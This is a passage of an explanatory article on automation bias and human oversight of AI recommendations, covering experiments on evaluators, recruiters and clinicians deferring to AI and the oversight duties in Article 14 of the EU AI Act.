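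Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* (2026) reports that evaluators agreed with GPT-4 54% of the time when they worked without it, and roughly 75% of the time in both groups that saw its recommendations. Most of the AI's influence therefore came from the recommendation rather than the rationale. The rationale mainly affected rejections. It reduced the number of weak proposals that evaluators passed, but substantially increased the number of proposals they rejected against the judgment of the four experts. Wrongly rejecting a proposal in the first round is harder to correct than wrongly passing one, because other reviewers see only the proposals that pass.

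The researchers' claim about quality has changed. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, a 2025 conference paper on the same experiment, reported that evaluators with either kind of AI help outperformed those without it. In the 2026 paper quoted by Wright, only the bare recommendations improved decisions. In both versions, the rationale brought no improvement over the recommendation alone, so that is the safer conclusion. "Improvement" here means closer agreement with four people, which doesn't prove that the chosen projects went on to succeed.

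Mouse-movement records showed that evaluators who clicked more while considering a failure on factual grounds were more likely to overrule GPT-4, especially if they had a rationale to examine. Checking may have led them to disagree. But Lane and colleagues note that people who already disagreed may have clicked around for material to justify themselves.

MIT Solve has since used AI in its actual screening. Its report *Did AI Get It Right?* says that human reviewers judged 63% of the AI's rationales for rejection clear and accurate enough to send to applicants. An evaluator who treats every such rationale as sound would therefore rely on many that did not meet that standard.

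A better AI can also make professionals less careful. HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* discusses a field experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua on professional recruiters assessing job applications. Recruiters who received higher-quality AI recommendations put in less effort and judged applicants less accurately than those who received lower-quality ones. This fits the calculation that checking is less worthwhile when the AI is more accurate, except that the recruiters cut back too much.

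### The legal duty of human oversight

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk, which include software for selecting job applicants and many medical devices. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that overseers can understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, and intervene or stop it. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act names, and to disregard, override or reverse any output.

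These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Amendments that EU legislators agreed in May 2026 postponed the dates to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

An explanation alone could hardly meet Article 14. It may help a person interpret an output, and the article mentions interpretation tools. But it does not give that person the power to overrule the system, and in Jabbour and colleagues' study, clinicians followed a biased AI even when a heatmap showed the evidence of its bias. The Act separately requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A radiologist who can accept a recommendation with one click but must write a report to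 reject it has little of that authority in practice.

The wording on automation bias requires only that people be able to stay aware of the tendency, not that anyone show they resist it. Planted errors made the physicians in Pakistan less accurate even after 20 hours of training, though a provider might argue that a warning and a training course are enough. An organisation that wants oversight to work in practice would have to test its staff on cases where the AI is wrong, and also count how many correct recommendations they reject.
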